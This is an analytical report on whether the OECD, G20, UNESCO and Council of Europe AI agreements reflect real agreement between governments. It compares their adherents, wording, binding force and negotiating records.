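# Do the OECD, G20 and UNESCO AI principles show genuine agreement between governments?

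## What are the four agreements, and who joined them?

Between 2019 and 2024 governments adopted four international texts on how states, companies and others should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich market democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, took up a set of AI Principles drawn from it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law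 where AI is used.

Officials present these texts as proof that states agree on how to govern AI, while sceptics reply that governments give up nothing by accepting them. The dispute is partly about which governments accepted which texts, and the commonly cited figures (42 countries, 193 states) are easy to misread.

### The OECD Recommendation, May 2019

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to convene an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society joined it and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee turned their work into a draft recommendation and approved it in mid-March. The OECD Council, where every member government has a seat, adopted the recommendation at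 ministerial level on 22 May 2019. The recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation.

A recommendation is a formal text in which an international organisation advises states on what to do. It carries political weight but is not legally binding, so lawyers class it as soft law. The OECD also has a stronger instrument, the Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, but it did not use one here. The OECD says only that its recommendations represent "a political commitment" and that governments should "do their best to implement them".

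The OECD adopts its standards by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote if no state objects strongly enough to block it (OECD, 2025). Adoption of the Recommendation therefore shows that every member could tolerate it, but not necessarily that every member wanted it.

States outside the OECD can also join the Recommendation, and any state that has formally accepted it is called an adherent. The launch announcement, preserved in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica later became OECD members, which did not change the total. An OECD implementation report (2024) counted 46 adherents as of December 2023, made up of 38 members and eight others (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania,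 Singapore and Ukraine). That was four more than at the launch four and a half years earlier.

The OECD Recommendation now appears to have 48 adherents, made up of 47 states and the European Union. When ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents "now including the EU", which is the same 46 states and the EU. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, as one of ten non-OECD adherents according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). That fits if the ten are the eight earlier states, Saudi Arabia and the EU. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in August 2026, so either nobody had updated it or the figure now leaves the EU out.

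### The G20 AI Principles, June 2019

The G20 has no founding treaty and passes no binding rules. Its members negotiate declarations by consensus. Its trade and digital economy ministers set out a list of AI principles at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* reported. The list follows the OECD's headings, from inclusive growth to accountability. The leaders took it up at their Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June.

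In paragraph 12 of the Osaka declaration, the G20 leaders "commit to a human-centered approach to AI" but only "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles", which they describe as drawn from the OECD Recommendation ("The World and Japan" Database, 2019). In diplomatic usage, welcoming a text means greeting it favourably, which is weaker than endorsing it and much weaker than adopting it. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that tallies summit promises, lists the human-centred approach among the Osaka commitments and puts the clause about the Principles in square brackets.

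The OECD has not been consistent about this. The background note to its Recommendation uses "welcomed", while its 2024 implementation report and a history page on its website use "endorsed". The Osaka declaration supports only "welcomed".

Even so, the G20 text brought in China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which the OECD could not do alone. Of the other 13 countries then in the G20 alongside the EU, eleven belonged to the OECD, and Argentina and Brazil had adhered to its principles from outside. None of the six had a seat on the Council that adopted the OECD wording, yet within six weeks their leaders had endorsed a declaration that welcomed principles taken from it. The declaration is important evidence for the claim that states share a view of AI, because it is where OECD language first reached China, Russia and India.

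It is also limited evidence. Of those six governments, only Saudi Arabia is known to have later adhered to the Recommendation itself. India does not appear among the adherents that the OECD named for December 2023, although it was a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative that merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* explains that countries must now adhere to the Recommendation to join the partnership, but this condition applies only to new members, so India's membership does not show that it adheres. The six governments also welcomed the 2019 wording, which the OECD has since revised twice, in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system and in May 2024 to cover matters such as disinformation and the safe shutdown of systems that behave in undesired ways.

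Leaders reaffirmed the G20 Principles at the South Africa summit on 22 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, although the United States boycotted that meeting.

### The UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, called for a global text on AI ethics in November 2019. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, who wrote a draft and revised it after a public consultation. Governments then negotiated over two online sessions in April and June 2021, with weeks of informal talks in between. The General Conference adopted the result without a vote on 23 November 2021. Like the OECD text, it is a recommendation, and Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* reported at the time that states would apply it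 on a "voluntary" basis.

The figure of 193 states is UNESCO's whole membership in November 2021. A government outside the OECD has to choose to become an adherent, but a UNESCO member was counted among the 193 if it belonged to the organisation and didn't force a vote. UNESCO's constitution requires only a simple majority to pass a recommendation, so a lone opponent that forced a vote could not have blocked the text and would only have shown publicly that it was alone.

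Far fewer than 193 member states took part in the drafting. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records written comments from 48 member states on the first draft. Experts from 70 countries joined the informal talks, and 102 member states attended the formal sessions. The other 91, nearly half the membership, were not necessarily indifferent, since small foreign ministries cannot staff every negotiation, but these sessions offer no evidence of what their governments thought.

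UNESCO's 193 members did not include every country. The United Nations also has 193 members, but the two lists differ. In 2021, the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein belonged to the UN but not to UNESCO, while Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue belonged to UNESCO but not to the UN. The United States, which has the largest AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It followed the negotiations as a non-member observer, as did the Holy See, but had no vote on the "global" agreement. It came under the text when it rejoined in July 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

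### The Council of Europe Framework Convention, May 2024

Unlike the other three, the fourth text is a binding treaty. It is a framework convention, which sets general duties and lets each party choose how to meet them. Norway, for instance, has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

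Work began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether such a treaty was feasible, and a successor committee negotiated the text from 2022. The Council of Europe lists its 46 member states, the EU and eleven non-member states as participants. Five of the eleven were its permanent observers (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), and the others were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China, India and Brazil did not take part. Russia had stopped being a member of the Council of Europe in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the 46 members' foreign ministers, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

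Adopting a treaty does not bind any state. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies to consent to be bound. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force and binds those states. This treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Until then, a signatory has little obligation beyond not undermining the treaty's purpose.

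The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and nine states and the EU signed that day. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU. EU countries are not listed individually because the EU signed as a bloc. Fifteen of the 20 states are Council of Europe members outside the EU, and only four others in that group, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, have not signed. The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, so six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations have not signed. The list shows only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026, so the only binding text of the four does not yet bind anyone. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly was still urging governments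 to sign and ratify the convention, in a draft resolution accompanying Karamanli's (2026) report, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*.

### Where six large states stand

The table gives the position of six governments in late 2026. "Member" in the UNESCO column means that the state belonged to UNESCO when the organisation adopted the text.

| State | OECD Recommendation | G20 Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe Convention |
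| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Adherent since 2019 | Welcomed | Outside in 2021; member from 2023 | Signed 2024, not ratified |
| United Kingdom | Adherent since 2019 | Welcomed | Member | Signed 2024, not ratified |
| Brazil | Adherent since 2019, as a non-member | Welcomed | Member | Not signed |
| China | Not known to have adhered | Welcomed | Member | Not signed |
| India | Not known to have adhered | Welcomed | Member | Not signed |
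| Russia | Not known to have adhered | Welcomed | Member | Not signed |

Britain is the only one of the six that accepted each text at the first opportunity. China, India and Russia accepted two, both as part of a group, one in a summit declaration and the other in an assembly that took no vote. None of the three has individually endorsed the OECD text, though any state can. Brazil endorsed it on the first day, although it had no say on the Council that adopted it.

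### Words, meaning and conduct

Whether this is genuine agreement depends on what counts as agreement. Governments can accept the same wording, interpret it in the same way, which is harder, and then do what it requires. Each level needs its own kind of evidence, and reaching one does not guarantee reaching the next.

The evidence that governments agree on wording is the texts themselves, the lists of who accepted them, and the reuse of their wording elsewhere. The OECD's 2024 report notes that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, which is a fairly strong sign that the definition suits many governments.

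Governments' interpretations of terms such as "human rights" or "human-centred" are harder to observe, because a government that reads them in its own way has no reason to announce it. The best evidence comes from negotiating records, where states whose amendments were rejected ask for their objections to be put on file. The UNESCO rapporteur's report is unusually useful and shows, for example, that Russia asked the meeting to note that not all countries recognise the concept of gender diversity. Formal declarations attached to a treaty can also reveal such differences.

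The evidence on conduct includes laws, budgets, ratifications and practices that governments have given up. Under the UNESCO text, AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance, but within days of its adoption Inter Press Service pointed out that some member states were known to use them that way. New policies alone don't show that an agreement changed what governments do. The 46 adherents and the EU had reported 850 AI policy initiatives to the OECD by January 2024, but governments filed those reports themselves, and many would have written an AI strategy with or without a Recommendation. An agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, matters more. The most telling cases are those in which a text conflicted with something a government wanted to do and the government changed course.

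## What did states commit themselves to?

An agreement can change what a government does only if it sets out something for the government to do. Most of the OECD's principles describe how companies and other users of AI should behave. UNESCO's text contains a long and fairly specific list of tasks for governments, which they are free to decline. The Council of Europe treaty contains legal duties but leaves each state much freedom in how to meet them. Most of the points below about the OECD principles also apply to the G20 list drawn from them.

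### The OECD text: duties for AI actors, suggestions for governments

Adherents are supposed to "promote and implement" five principles and follow five policy recommendations. The principles mostly concern "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate the system.

| Heading | Who should act | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
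| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders (everyone whom AI involves or affects) | Pursue good outcomes for people and the planet |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | AI actors | Respect these values and build in safeguards such as human oversight |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Disclose what systems can do and help people understand and challenge outputs |
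| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Nobody named | Keep systems safe and make it possible to override them |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answer for their systems, keep records and manage risks |
| 2.1 Research and development | Governments | Consider public investment and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 AI ecosystem | Governments | Foster access to data, computing power and know-how |
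| 2.3 Policy environment | Governments | Promote flexible policy, consider controlled testing, review regulation |
| 2.4 Skills and jobs | Governments | Prepare people for change and take steps towards a fair transition for workers |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Governments | Share knowledge and promote common technical standards |

The principles apply to a government as an AI actor when it uses AI, for instance to check benefit claims, but it has much less to do as a regulator. The policy recommendations use the word "consider" four times. For example, governments should "consider promoting" mechanisms for sharing data, which does not oblige them to promote such mechanisms or set one up. The firmest wording is in the passage on jobs, where governments should "take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers.

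Both halves of the text contain many qualifiers. "As appropriate" appears seven times, and four passages tie a duty to the state of the art. Other duties apply only "where feasible and useful" or "where technically feasible", or depend on an AI actor's role, context and ability to act. Some of these qualifiers are sensible, since the same principles must cover a spam filter and a system that helps diagnose cancer. A duty tied to the state of the art also becomes stricter as techniques improve. But nobody has the job of deciding what is appropriate, so each adherent decides for itself.

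This wording fits the OECD's "expectation" that adherents will do their best, which commits them to making an effort rather than reaching a result. The Recommendation has no procedure for complaining about an adherent that makes no effort.

### What would break clause 1.3(iii)?

Under clause 1.3(iii), AI actors should, "where feasible and useful", give the people affected by an AI system's output plain information about the data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind it. If a bank used AI to turn down a loan application and gave no reason, it could answer that nobody can explain the model's output in plain terms, or that an explanation would not help the applicant. Because of the "and/or", it could also disclose its data sources but withhold the logic.

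Even if the bank has clearly fallen short of the principle, its government may not have. The government's part is to promote and implement the principle, and publishing some guidance for banks would arguably do that. The clause does not require the government to pass a law, fund a regulator or give the applicant a right to complain.

A government would clearly breach the clause only by doing something extreme, such as passing a law that forbids banks to explain AI decisions. A tax office that refused to explain any of its own AI decisions, even where it easily could, would probably be in clear breach too. If the office kept only its fraud-detection model secret, the breach would be doubtful, because it could argue that an explanation would mainly help fraudsters. The clause therefore rules out very little that a government is likely to want to do.

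### What the OECD changed in 2023 and 2024

The OECD added the "feasible and useful" condition in May 2024. The earlier version had only the general proviso about context and the state of the art. Under that version, people harmed by an AI system should have been able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Ministers moved the plain-language requirement into clause 1.3(iii) and added the new condition there. People who want to challenge an output should now receive information that lets them do so, but the text no longer requires this information to be plain.

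The new clause gives more detail about what AI actors should disclose, but its condition makes disclosure easier to avoid. The OECD revised the text partly to address generative AI. Developers of large language models often cannot trace an answer to particular factors, which may be why negotiators wanted the condition.

The November 2023 definition of an AI system covers systems with implicit objectives, systems that generate content and systems that keep changing after deployment. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went further and changed the principles themselves:

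- **Override and shutdown.** Mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's background note refers to "human interaction" here, but the clause itself does not mention humans or name anyone who should build the mechanisms.
- **Misuse.** AI actors' safeguards should also deal with uses outside a system's intended purpose and with misuse, whether or not it is deliberate.
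- **Information integrity.** AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- **Environment.** Environmental sustainability joined growth and well-being among the goals, without any target or limit.

Almost all of this adds to what AI actors should do. The main addition for governments is that they should regulate by outcomes and work with other jurisdictions to make their rules compatible, again "as appropriate".

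The revision also changed the follow-up. The 2019 text required the OECD's digital policy committee to "monitor" implementation and to report to the Council within five years "and regularly thereafter". The current text drops the instruction to monitor and requires the committee to report by May 2029 and then "at least every ten years". The adherents themselves have no duty to report. The committee could now wait until 2039 to deliver the report after next, which is a long time for a text that the OECD amended twice in its first five years. It can report sooner, though, and the new wording sets a maximum interval, which "regularly" did not.

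### The UNESCO text: specific tasks on a voluntary basis

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has 141 numbered paragraphs, many of which begin "Member States should". It starts with four values: human rights and dignity, flourishing ecosystems, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles make these values more concrete. Five of them (safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability) largely overlap with the OECD's principles. The other five are proportionality, sustainability, human oversight, public awareness of AI, and governance that involves many groups and adapts over time.

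The principles are then turned into tasks in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health.

The difference from the OECD text is clearest in the details. If the bank's refusal affected the loan applicant's rights, the applicant should be able to learn the reasons under UNESCO's transparency principle. The applicant should also be able to put their case to a designated member of staff with the power to correct the decision. Governments have specific tasks too. They should:

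- adopt a regulatory framework for assessing the ethical impact of AI, particularly AI that public authorities use;
- refuse to give AI systems legal personality;
- set aside public money for schemes that respond to the needs of women and girls, and include a gender action plan in digital policy;
- make sure that humans take the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment;
- make sure that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system, refuse to do so and ask for a human.

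The UNESCO text also flatly prohibits using AI for social scoring, for mass surveillance, or where it would do disproportionate environmental damage. An outsider could check several of these points by reading a country's budget or laws, but could hardly do so with the OECD's recommendations to governments.

These provisions are detailed, but under the adopting clause member states apply them "on a voluntary basis" and in line with their own constitutional practice. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind states anyway, so the phrase probably changes nothing in law, but it does make it harder to accuse a government of breaking its word. The monitoring provisions are also weak. States should evaluate their own policies "according to their specific conditions", with no deadline, and they "may wish to consider" tools such as an ethics commission. UNESCO also chose not to give a single definition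 of AI, reasoning that any definition would need to change with the technology, which gives governments some room to decide which systems the text covers.

### The Council of Europe treaty: binding duties, flexible means

The Framework Convention replaces "should" with "shall". Its standard formula is that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to achieve some aim. The word "maintain" is important because a party may meet its obligations with laws it already has, according to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is a good guide to what the drafters meant. It says that administrative measures, guidance and other steps without legal force can also be enough, and that the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights or new human rights obligations. A state with strong laws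 on privacy and discrimination could therefore ratify the treaty and change fairly little, as the drafters intended.

Each party has general duties to keep AI consistent with its existing human rights obligations and to protect democratic institutions and processes. Seven principles cover dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The drafters deliberately kept these principles very general.

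The articles on remedies are more concrete. Where an AI system could have a "significant" effect on human rights, the party must ensure that relevant information is documented and that affected people have an effective way to complain to the authorities. If the system made or "substantially informed" a decision, those people must also get enough of this information to contest it. Each party decides what "significant" and "substantially informed" mean, within its existing human rights obligations.

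Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those values. Each party makes this judgement itself and may choose a milder measure than a ban.

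The provisions on follow-up are the firmest part of the treaty. Each party must report on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to a Conference of the Parties made up of all the states that have joined and the EU. It must also give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home, although according to the explanatory report, such a body may be part of a government department. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no court, and the Conference can only recommend how to interpret the treaty.

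States cannot opt out of individual articles. The only reservation they may make concerns the division of powers in federal states. Governments that wanted room for manoeuvre therefore had to get it into the text itself, and the article on scope gives them a good deal:

- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. These activities must still respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. Ordinary policing stays within scope unless national security is at stake.
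- **Defence.** Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty altogether. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.
- **Research.** The treaty does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

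Neither the OECD nor the UNESCO recommendation contains a general exemption for defence or national security. Because the recommendations are not legally binding, governments had less reason to ask for one.

### The compromise on private companies

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, which includes most commercial development of AI. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from this activity, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's main chapters to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must formally declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

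In its response to the draft, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly wrote that it had "always considered" that private actors should fall within the treaty's scope. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported the assembly's regret that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", and warned of a significant loophole. Vladislava Stoyanova's legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the setting of the negotiations shaped how the treaty treats public and private actors. The clause suggests that states could not agree on a common rule. States could sign whether or not they wanted full coverage of companies, because each defines its own version of the duty.

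The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the duty binds every party and that acknowledging a risk does not amount to addressing it. The drafters also expect states that choose other measures to develop their approach over time. This answers part of the objection, since a party that did nothing about private companies would be in breach. But the report allows parties to rely on voluntary measures, so a state could arguably comply by encouraging an industry code of conduct. Parties can also amend their declarations, so one that had promised full coverage could later withdraw the promise.

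The Dutch Treaty Database records only three declarations on this point. Norway promised without qualification to apply the main chapters directly. Ukraine said it will take other measures but did not name them. The EU declared in May 2026 that it will apply the main chapters, by implementing its AI Act, to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

The EU's declaration sounds as strong as Norway's, but on private companies the EU has in effect promised to carry out the AI Act, which it had already passed in June 2024, before the treaty opened for signature. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, have not yet filed a declaration and can wait until they ratify.

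### Is the wording looser where the duty is more binding?

Governments may accept precise wording only when it cannot bind them. The three texts cover several of the same subjects, so comparing them can test this idea.

| Subject | OECD (not binding) | UNESCO (not binding, "voluntary") | Council of Europe treaty (binding once in force) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | AI actors should make people aware | States should ensure that people can tell, refuse and ask for a human | Parties must "seek to ensure" notice, as appropriate |
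| Explaining decisions | AI actors should explain where feasible and useful | People should get reasons and a review by staff | Parties must ensure that people can contest decisions, above a threshold |
| Unacceptable uses | None listed | Some uses ruled out by name | Each party must assess whether to ban uses that it finds incompatible |
| Reporting | A committee reports, at least every ten years after 2029 | States evaluate themselves, with no deadline | Each party must report within two years |
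| Oversight body | Not required | States may consider an ethics commission | Each party must have an independent one |

The first three rows support the idea when we compare UNESCO's text with the treaty. Different groups of states wrote the two texts, which could explain the gap, but some governments accepted both. Norway and the United Kingdom belonged to UNESCO when it adopted its text, which ruled out certain uses of AI by name. Three years later they signed the treaty, which only requires them to consider whether any use should be banned.

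The OECD text does not fit the claim, because it binds nobody yet its wording is as loose as the treaty's on most subjects and looser on some. The last two rows contradict the claim, because the binding text is also the most exact about reporting and oversight. A narrower version still holds. In the treaty, governments accepted firm duties about procedure, such as filing reports and setting up oversight bodies, but kept for themselves the decision on which uses of AI are unacceptable.

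## Did states agree on the meaning, or only on the words?

The negotiating records are the best evidence of what governments meant, but they are uneven. Little is public about the talks on the Council of Europe treaty. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, states held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors because the United States did not want to reveal countries' positions. For the OECD text, Natorski relies on an anonymous interview with a government representative, and reports that the chair steered the debate towards something the United States could accept.

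UNESCO's negotiations left a much fuller record, because their rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, noted objections state by state.

### What the negotiators argued about

The 102 member states at the formal sessions got through only a small part of the text in April 2021, so experts from 70 countries met informally before the June session. They worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in more than 40 hours of meetings over 12 days, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). They averaged roughly eight minutes per amendment, although some paragraphs took hours.

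States probably disagreed more than the record shows. The chair accepted only substantive amendments that were highly important to the country proposing them, and he rejected late ones. Many delegates withdrew proposals that found no support. In her account of the disagreements, the rapporteur names only seven states, most often Iran and Russia. She does not mention China or India, so readers cannot tell from her report how either country understands the text it accepted.

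Human rights caused one of the sharpest disputes. Under paragraph 65, governments should keep AI consistent with human rights law and take account of religion and local custom, but with "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia wanted to delete the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The other states considered the paragraph a delicate compromise and kept both. Human rights still come first, but "due regard" leaves governments some room to argue about how far that precedence extends.

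In other cases a government accepted a phrase but recorded its own interpretation. Iran agreed to a "multi-stakeholder approach" to data protection, but asked the rapporteur to note that its understanding of the term came from the Tunis Agenda, which a UN summit adopted in 2005. Under that document, public policy on the internet is the sovereign right of states. Most campaigners for multi-stakeholder governance want companies and civil society to have a larger say. Russia and Iran also objected to protection for whistle-blowers, arguing that their laws made no such distinction and the provision would be "meaningless in the national context". The provision stayed in the text, and both governments later let the text pass without a vote.

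Russia lost two more arguments. It wanted to replace "gender diversity" with "gender equality", or to mention boys and men. It also argued that evaluating countries was not UNESCO's job and that reviews of their readiness should happen only on request. Many states disagreed but pointed out that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States", which gave Russia much of what it wanted.

Democracies had objections too. The United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the Universal Declaration's wording on privacy, which protects people from "arbitrary interference", to a plain statement that privacy is a right. Several states did not want to create rights beyond those in the Declaration, so the negotiators stopped describing access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights. Japan did not want to rule out legal personality for AI because there was no international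 consensus on it. Singapore worried that a clause on sharing code and datasets did not say who should receive them.

These objections are narrower than Iran's and Russia's, but the disagreement extended beyond those two governments. Natorski writes that many countries wanted to keep decisions about AI at the national level, while others wanted universal co-operation. An earlier study, *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024), draws on states' written positions and recordings of the debates. It attributes the compromise to "normative hybridity" and "normative ambiguity", which roughly mean that the text mixes norms from different traditions and leaves some of them open to more than one reading. Natorski calls agreements of this kind fragile.

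### What changed between the draft and the final text

Comparing the experts' text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with the final version shows what governments wanted to change. Some of the edits may date from early 2021, when UNESCO staff revised the draft in response to written comments.

| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Final text, November 2021 |
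| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for equal treatment | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Include neither by name, but end with "any other grounds" |
| Decisions based on AI | People have "the right to be aware" of them | People "should be fully informed" of them |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No ban | AI should not serve either purpose |
| Customs and human rights | Respect for customs, within human rights law | The same, plus the "precedence" of human rights |
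| National AI laws | Ethical standards can help in "harmonizing" them | Ethical standards can help in "developing" norms |
| International law | States should create a legal framework for co-operation | No such framework |
| Comparing countries | UNESCO could publish a comparative index | No index |
| General duty | States and others "must respect" the principles | They "should respect" them |

Governments strengthened some parts of the text and weakened others. They added the bans on social scoring and mass surveillance. They removed users' "right" to know whether they are dealing with a machine, but the task they gave states in its place goes further. They weakened the text mainly where it would have let outsiders rank governments or press them to make their laws more alike.

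Ambiguity helped states agree, for example, on the list of grounds for equal treatment. They could not agree on it in April, and the plenary at first did not approve a working group's version. The final wording includes "any other grounds", which lets governments differ on whether sexual orientation is covered without having to say so.

In the 2020 draft, the experts wrote that they were dealing with features of AI "on which there is large international consensus". The final text leaves out those words.

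### The dispute over paragraph 75

Under paragraph 75 of UNESCO's Recommendation, governments should promote open data and consider measures such as public repositories for data and source code that they fund or hold. In June 2021, Russia and Iran asked to add a reference to domestic legislation, saying that progress on open data had to be in line with national law. A large majority opposed this. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, they argued that the Recommendation was non-binding and that everyone understood it to respect each country's laws. They had also agreed in the informal talks not to weaken the text. The meeting rejected the proposal "by consensus", and Russia asked for its concern to be recorded.

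This episode is good evidence that the wording mattered to governments. By the majority's reasoning, the Russian and Iranian phrase would have changed nothing in law, so they could have accepted it without giving anything up. They probably refused because an unqualified sentence is more useful later. For example, a campaigner who wants a ministry to publish its data can quote it, and the ministry cannot reply that the sentence defers to national law.

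But the majority's reasoning also supports the sceptics. States could accept a strong sentence on open data because it bound none of them, and a government that preferred to keep its data closed could agree to it and still do so. The majority also had no general objection to deferring to national law. The final paragraph on privacy includes the words "while respecting relevant national, regional and international legal frameworks", which were not in the 2020 draft. If the text had been a treaty, some of the states that in effect outvoted Russia might well have wanted the Russian phrase themselves.

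The two readings are compatible. Governments cared about the words, but strong wording committed them to little. A later exchange shows how this helped to keep the wording strong. Russia, seeking to limit the Recommendation, proposed that states should apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several others thought this was obvious but agreed to add it. When the meeting then discussed how firmly to address the role of business, other states cited the new phrase as a reason not to weaken the text too much.

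### Is vague agreement worth having?

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that broad principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Medicine has broad principles too, but doctors share a duty to their patients, and professional bodies and courts have spent a long time turning the principles into rules. AI developers have much less of this. Also in 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found five widely shared principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. According to Natorski's summary of the results, the guidelines differed substantively in how they interpreted and applied these principles.

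Both studies predate the UNESCO text, and neither is mainly about treaties or negotiations between states. Still, the UNESCO record fits their findings well. Governments agreed on the terms "privacy" and "multi-stakeholder" while disagreeing about what those terms involved. They asked the rapporteur to record this disagreement, but officials quote the Recommendation rather than the rapporteur.

Analysts at Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, found a similar weakness in the final wording. Their *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) welcomed the text's firmer grounding in human rights law but warned that terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies were undefined. Governments could therefore interpret these terms in ways that conflict with their human rights obligations.

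The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more favourable view of unfinished agreement. In an incompletely theorised agreement, people accept a rule or practice although they disagree about the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes participants in legal disputes who cannot agree on an abstract principle and so settle on a particular outcome, with only as much theory as the case needs. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he adds agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, which help people who disagree about a great deal to write a constitution. People then disagree about particular cases instead, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004).

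The UNESCO text contains both types. The idea in paragraph 23 that every human belongs to a greater whole comes from the African philosophy of Ubuntu. The United Kingdom asked for the source, and the paragraph then passed without any government having to adopt the philosophy. The rule that AI systems should not have legal personality is a specific practice, and it had strong support apart from Japan's comment. The bans on social scoring and mass surveillance are less specific because the text defines neither term, so a government can deny that its own cameras amount to mass surveillance.

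Sunstein's defence is weaker for abstract principles like these than for a constitution. Courts decide case by case what freedom of speech covers, and gradually settle what the drafters left open. No court or other body has the power to do this for the UNESCO or OECD principles, so two governments can keep incompatible readings indefinitely.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, although they were writing about scholars rather than states. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about more distant ones to back the same policies for different reasons. They thought this made sense when a disagreement was hard to resolve and the practical need was urgent. They also warned of a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" in which a badly drafted agreement settles on vague principles, and people stop discussing their differences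 but still get no concrete policy.

This criticism applies more to the OECD principles than to UNESCO's text. Most of the OECD's recommendations to governments are to consider or encourage something, while UNESCO's text includes definite tasks, such as adopting a gender action plan.

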